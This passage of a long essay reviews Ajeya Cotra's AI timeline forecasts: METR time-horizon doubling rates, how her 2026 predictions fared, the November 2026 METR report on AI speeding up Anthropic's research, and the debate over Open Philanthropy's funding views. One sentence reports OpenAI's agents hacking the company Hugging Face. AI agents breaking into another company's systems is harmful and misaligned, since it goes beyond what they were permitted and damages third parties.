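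She traced her error to the trend she had extrapolated. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons had doubled about every seven months, which she had rounded to twice a year. That rate implied a time horizon of 20 hours by the end of 2026, which she raised to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. In 2025 alone, the horizon had doubled every three and a half months. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from that year alone.

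She had also counted from 1 January instead of 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The table below starts from five hours and shows how much each choice matters.

| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from 1 January | End of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Her rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours | 23 hours |
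| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Changing the start date shifts the slow trend's forecast by a few hours, while changing the trend can more than triple the forecast. Both faster trends give forecasts above 40 hours, her 80th percentile, so her range was too narrow as well as too low.

She could have known this in January, because Greenblatt had estimated in an August 2025 post for Redwood Research that the doubling time was about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Counting from 24 November, a doubling time of 135 days would have given 39 hours. Cotra wrote that the faster rate was less salient to her than the "two doublings a year" she had absorbed.

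Forecasting from the latest year isn't always safer, because a single year contains only a few record-setting models and one lucky result can distort the trend. But here there was another reason to distrust the long trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The seven-year trend averages over both ranges, but the rapid doublings of 2025 came in the harder one, since the best models had already reached about 40 minutes by early 2025.

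Other forecasters made a similar correction around the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the project's "automated coder" milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of this change.

In March, Cotra guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Extending the 2025 trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives about the same figure. She also doubted that the measure would still mean much at that length. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can split a month-long project and almost always should split a year-long one. If AI agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, some might manage a project while others do the parts,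 and together they could handle work of almost any length.

She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can do without understanding the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. If that is the better measure, the length of tasks that agents can complete, measured in one person's time, could start to grow much faster than it has, which makes any extrapolation for the end of 2026 unreliable.

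Cotra did not raise her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be automated. Some other forecasters had told her in January that it seemed high, but by March it felt about right to her again. Research also needs judgment and creativity, and AI still seemed worse than people at both. She thought automation was a lot more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out soon.

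### Where the 2026 predictions stand

METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks in the first half of the year. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In July Wiblin could say only that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added much longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

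If a work week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low and the result is around her 80th percentile. The figures also support her diagnosis. Extending the 2025 trend from Opus 4.5 to 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives about 32 hours, while extending the seven-year trend gives only 13. Her March guess of over 100 hours may prove slightly too high, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in early September would become about 85 by the end of December.

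The measurements aren't precise enough to distinguish 85 hours from 100. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons, and Cotra's error was in the doubling time.

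Her forecast for the Epoch index was much better. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models now lead the index. The final score will probably be 169 or slightly higher.

Revenue is growing faster than she expected for the second year running. In July, Wiblin said OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for annualised revenue of $200 billion by the end of the year. The result will depend on December's revenue, but anything above $110 billion would mean her forecast was too low again. The July projection is within her range, which ran up to $300 billion, so this time she had allowed for the possibility.

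AI did better in mathematics than she predicted. She had expected about 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by December and a lower score on the harder fourth tier. In September, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest version. The overall index, by contrast, was still three points short of her forecast.

Her prediction that AI would not produce a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal also failed. By July, Wiblin was discussing an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. It is debatable whether that counts as writing a paper "from scratch", but the mathematics was no longer the obstacle. A model that gets nearly everything right on FrontierMath can very probably also solve the hardest olympiad problem, as she expected, though an olympiad requires a written proof, while FrontierMath requires only a final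 answer.

She seems to have been right to be more cautious about messy practical work. Wiblin found in July that AI managers still struggled to run a real café and shop, which is more like planning a large wedding than proving a theorem. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

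### Would the staff be missed?

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, nobody has reported a company whose research would barely slow down without its technical staff. Faisal describes new METR tests of judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use for its own research. METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

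Faisal also cites an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam of how AI performs on work inside AI companies. The tasks that AI completed 80% of the time were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of this gap arises because METR times human experts who start with little knowledge of the project. Wiblin suggested that someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four times, presumably because real work is less tidy and harder to check.

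If AI research is still not automated on 31 December, that will be weak evidence of whether Cotra's 10% estimate was good. She gave that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who thought automation almost impossible would have given it nearly 100%, which is only about 1.1 times as high.

### November 2026

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. Cotra had told Wiblin she wanted this kind of evidence from inside a company. On 6 November she called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, bigger than OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had said in an investor filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but Cotra thought it already had.

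She writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The 2027 date is not comparable to her earlier medians, because a naive extrapolation leaves out anything that might slow the process.

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast, though she stressed that the true speed-up could be substantially more or less. In early 2025, she had discussed a tenfold increase in labour as a milestone with Greenblatt and given it a 25% chance of happening by 2028. If she is right about Anthropic, one company reached that milestone in 2026.

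Cotra wrote that METR's report pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the group behind *AI 2027*. Four days later, that group revised its projections in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat the top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In 2025, Cotra had expected this to happen in the early 2030s.

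Both posts rely on the same METR report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's, so neither post is independent confirmation of the other.

Lifland and colleagues estimated their dates in several ways. If AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman researcher arrives in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on task automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI multiplies their labour gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which is how they read METR's estimate. But even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues were still unsure why the model had got this wrong, which is a reason to put less weight on its February 2027 date.

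Their milestone also differs from the one Cotra gave a 10% chance. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Cotra instead compared AI alone with AI and the company's existing staff together. If staff and AI together make progress twice as fast as people did before AI, AI alone would have to reach one and a half times that earlier pace to pass her test. Her standard is higher in one respect, because the people in her comparison also have AI, but they are a company's actual staff rather than the world's best researchers. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 without her milestone being reached that year.

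Other forecasters who focus on AI research have named dates in the next few years. In May, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) predicted that end-to-end automation would not come in 2026 but that a model might train its own successor within a year or two, certainly as a proof of concept with a model below the frontier. Barnett's median of around 2045, from December 2025, is for TAI as Cotra defined it in 2020, so much of the gap between it and the earlier dates comes from the definition.

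Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that the November forecasts tend to combine. The first is how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and the second is whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He moved strongly towards earlier dates for automation, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected and was improving faster. He moved only moderately on the second question. Sustained acceleration requires each gain in capability to add enough research effort to bring the next gain sooner, even with a fixed amount of computation. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on such acceleration, so the METR report supports it less strongly than it supports early automation.

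## Was the revision too small, and did the people around her shape it?

In 2022, Cotra moved her dates earlier, and most of her forecasts since then suggest further moves in the same direction. This looks suspicious, because a well-calibrated forecaster can't expect her probability to move in a particular direction. If she expects to consider an event more likely next year, she already has a reason to consider it more likely today.

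Her own figures for TAI by 2036 can illustrate the rule. She started at 15%. Suppose she had expected two years of thinking to end in one of two ways, with a one-in-three chance of moving up to 35% and a two-in-three chance of moving down to 5%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average to her starting point:

**⅓ × 35% + ⅔ × 5% = 15%**

If the chances had been reversed, the average would have been 25%, and she should have given that figure in 2020. The rule allows large moves as long as the possible rises and falls balance beforehand.

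### When is a string of revisions suspicious?

A single rise from 15% to 35% is unremarkable. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events she gives a 35% chance happen 35% of the time. Her forecasts that start at 15% can therefore reach 35% in up to 15/35, or 43%, of cases. If they reached it more often, the events would happen more than 15% of the time. By the same arithmetic, even a rise from 15% to 90% could happen in up to one case in six.

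The rule also applies to probabilities, not medians. Someone who gives 49% to TAI in 2030 and 51% to TAI in 2060 has a median of 2060. When she learns which it is, her median will either stay at 2060 or fall to 2030. So a series of falling medians is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. Cotra's later medians are also mostly for milestones other than TAI.

A longer run of rises would still prove little if they had one cause. If AI is advancing quickly, a calibrated forecaster who learns this from a few noisy results each year will revise in the same direction most years. Other people's revisions don't add much either. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky wrote that he now puts the probability of TAI by about 2031 at over 50%, whereas in November 2021 he had given 50% by 2060. He and Cotra worked together and watched the same systems improve, so their revisions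 mostly reflect the same surprise.

Forecasts on many separate questions are a better test. Steinhardt, whose contest had supplied Cotra's benchmark evidence, wrote in the same discussion that the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the surprise on the MATH test and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. Cotra's later short-range record is mixed. For 2025 she overestimated results on most benchmarks and underestimated revenue, which suggests that she doesn't consistently underestimate AI progress.

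The best argument that the 2022 revision was too small is that Cotra left out evidence she already had. In her post, she kept the old rate of algorithmic progress despite signs that progress was faster, and this criticism doesn't depend on her having revised her dates again later.

### The biases she named

Cotra wrote that "messy psychological stuff" explained much of the variation in people's dates, and she described how it might have affected hers. The most important reason she gave for thinking she wasn't moving far enough was that a bigger change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. She might get more credit, by what she called her unconscious calculation, if she held out some hope that she had been right all along.

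Other biases pushed her towards earlier dates. Most of her social group felt in their gut that TAI was close, and this probably helped many of them justify staking their careers on AI risk. The earlier dates also made her own career choices since 2020 look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though she thought almost everyone else in the world, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would have said the opposite. She admitted she was less curious about those people's objections than she should be in theory. She also spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI progressed quickly, partly because slower ones are harder to imagine and less gripping.

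Hearing mostly one side's arguments can bias a forecast even when every argument is sound. Suppose there are five good reasons to expect TAI sooner and five equally good reasons to expect it later. Someone whose friends mention four of the reasons to expect it sooner and only one to expect it later will move her date earlier. Cotra's post listed seven reasons for earlier dates and two for later ones. This bias would produce such a list, but so would TAI really being closer than she had thought.

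The rule about predictable revisions implies that a forecaster who knows she has moved too little should move further at once. Cotra described biases in both directions and was "not sure what to do with" them. She thought her new dates might be close to the median view among the people she spent most time with, though she might still expect TAI later than they did.

### Did the mood of her circle set both dates?

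A reader of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* made a stronger version of this argument in 2026. The reader doubted that one badly estimated input explained the late date, and suggested that social pressure and "vibes" might have more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance. The reader was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

The reader's evidence was that Cotra's revision moved in the same direction as the mood. Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computation for her, had also written a report that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%, and he later revised that estimate in the same direction as the mood too. Cotra had credited her revision more to reflection and conversation than to events, so the reader saw no clear reason for it to follow the mood unless the mood had caused it.

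Alexander replied that looking into the question had made him believe this less. He thought the date would have been far too late even if she had rounded the rate of algorithmic progress up instead of down. He added that anyone can make this accusation about any claim. Another participant warned that discounting people's forecasts because of their supposed motives is easy to justify and misleading. The reader who had raised the idea agreed that it was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify", but thought it was more acceptable to raise it about work done inside a large funder than about independent work.

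The reader also conceded that both revisions came before ChatGPT, which caused the biggest change of mood. This helps Cotra less than it seems to, because she wrote in August 2022 that very short timelines had already become much more common over the previous two years, both on LessWrong, the forum where she posted, and in parts of the machine-learning community.

Social pressure explains her 2020 date less well. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI without seeing the others'. Six of their median dates fell between 2024 and 2035, and the other two were 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy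 staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time, and that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

If Cotra had copied the people around her, her date would probably have been closer to 2034 than to 2050. Social influence could also explain a later date, if she was trying to look respectable to outsiders or to Karnofsky, whose public date was ten years later than hers. Because the theory can explain an early date by one audience and a late date by another, it predicts very little.

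Influence from the people around her is more plausible for 2022, because Cotra herself described the pressure. But some of her reasons, such as the price of chips, were easy to check, and Epoch AI later measured faster growth rates than she had assumed. If her friends pushed her towards earlier dates, that data supported a move in the same direction.

Davidson's modelling also supported her argument about investment and feedback. Someone who helped to build the model wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Davidson had the basic argument working in a spreadsheet by December 2021, eight months before Cotra's post. He spent the next year adding features and responding to comments, and an almost final version was ready well before ChatGPT. His report came out two months after ChatGPT, but this history suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't waiting for short timelines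 to become respectable.

### What the new date changed

The revision barely affected grants, which a staff shortage was already limiting. Cotra wasn't sure that changes within this range of dates mattered much for decisions, and her own work already suited earlier dates. She expected the main change to be that she and others who had made similar revisions would recruit more forcefully.

A larger revision could have mattered more. After the draft came out, Cotra told a questioner that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was "a big deal" and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She added that the organisation was working on projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines.

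One reader of the 2022 post thought Cotra's new picture of how TAI would arrive mattered more for research than her new date. If AI automates AI research first, people may need to make those research systems honest and transparent before they can make TAI safe. This would affect which safety projects deserve funding even if her median had stayed at 2050.

### Did Open Philanthropy steer by dates that were too late?

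Yudkowsky's complaint in December 2025 was more about power than forecasting. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the view that would decide whether his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got funding. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count evidence that it had let such people speak.

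He also didn't count its public statements that TAI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While others shout for people to get to the lifeboats, the man announces that his analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The man's caution may sound responsible, but it slows the evacuation.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research answered the point about money. He believed that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety spending at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than those Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. He also cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason for giving AI risk such high priority.

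The effect Shlegeris described can be as large as Cotra's revision. Suppose a funder gives TAI by 2036 a 15% chance but thinks its money would do three times as much good if TAI arrives by then. It should give early arrival a weight of 0.45 and everything else a weight of 0.85, so early arrival gets about 35% of the total. A funder that adopted Cotra's 2022 probability and thought its money equally useful in both cases would give early arrival the same share.

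Rohin Shah accepted that Open Philanthropy's median had been about 30 years but doubted that a shorter one would have changed its technical research grants much. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) lists him as a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. He recalled that while he was there, someone from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him their view on a question, so that grantees wouldn't fit their beliefs to the funder's. He found the refusal frustrating. He did think some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy, but more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

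Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, conceded that his timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an earlier exchange. But he argued that someone can make good decisions with mediocre predictions, as a trader can decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk without estimating the probability of every future price. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and a general rush to spend money.

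These answers do little to rebut Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity. He told Shlegeris that the harm depended on what would have happened without Open Philanthropy. In his view, only ChatGPT had made people pay attention, and after that the influence of Open Philanthropy's views did more harm than good. Shlegeris asked whether this meant his evidence about grants had never been relevant to the claim. That seems a fair question, since Yudkowsky had asked specifically about control of funding.

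Cotra's defenders also disputed how firmly anyone had held the 2050 date. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a post about how people describe AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that "no single institutional view exists" there. Another writer objected to calling the report's median a "doctrine". A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about 30 more years, but that didn't make it her insurer's doctrine that she would die in 2020.

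Yudkowsky also suspected that Open Philanthropy rewarded only one kind of disagreement. He wrote that it had run a contest for challenges to its views and given all the prize money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He suggested that superforecasters might also have guessed which answer Open Philanthropy wanted. Another participant replied that the superforecasters were far more sceptical than the people they were supposedly trying to please. In 2022 they predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025 in her 2020 draft. Yudkowsky accepted that the superforecasters might simply have been worse at forecasting AI than he had thought.

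One commenter who shared many of Yudkowsky's disappointments cited Cotra's revision against him, asking whether an organisation that had moved significantly in the right direction within two years could be hopelessly broken. But the new median was Cotra's own estimate, and she said it barely affected grants. The revision shows that an employee could publicly change her mind, which is less than Yudkowsky had asked for.

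Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra, because it had chosen her to form an opinion and then promoted the result. He thought the report would have done less harm if it had been labelled "obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his own work on short timelines as building on the report. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't imagine a sound argument based on it, even one for the short timelines he favoured.
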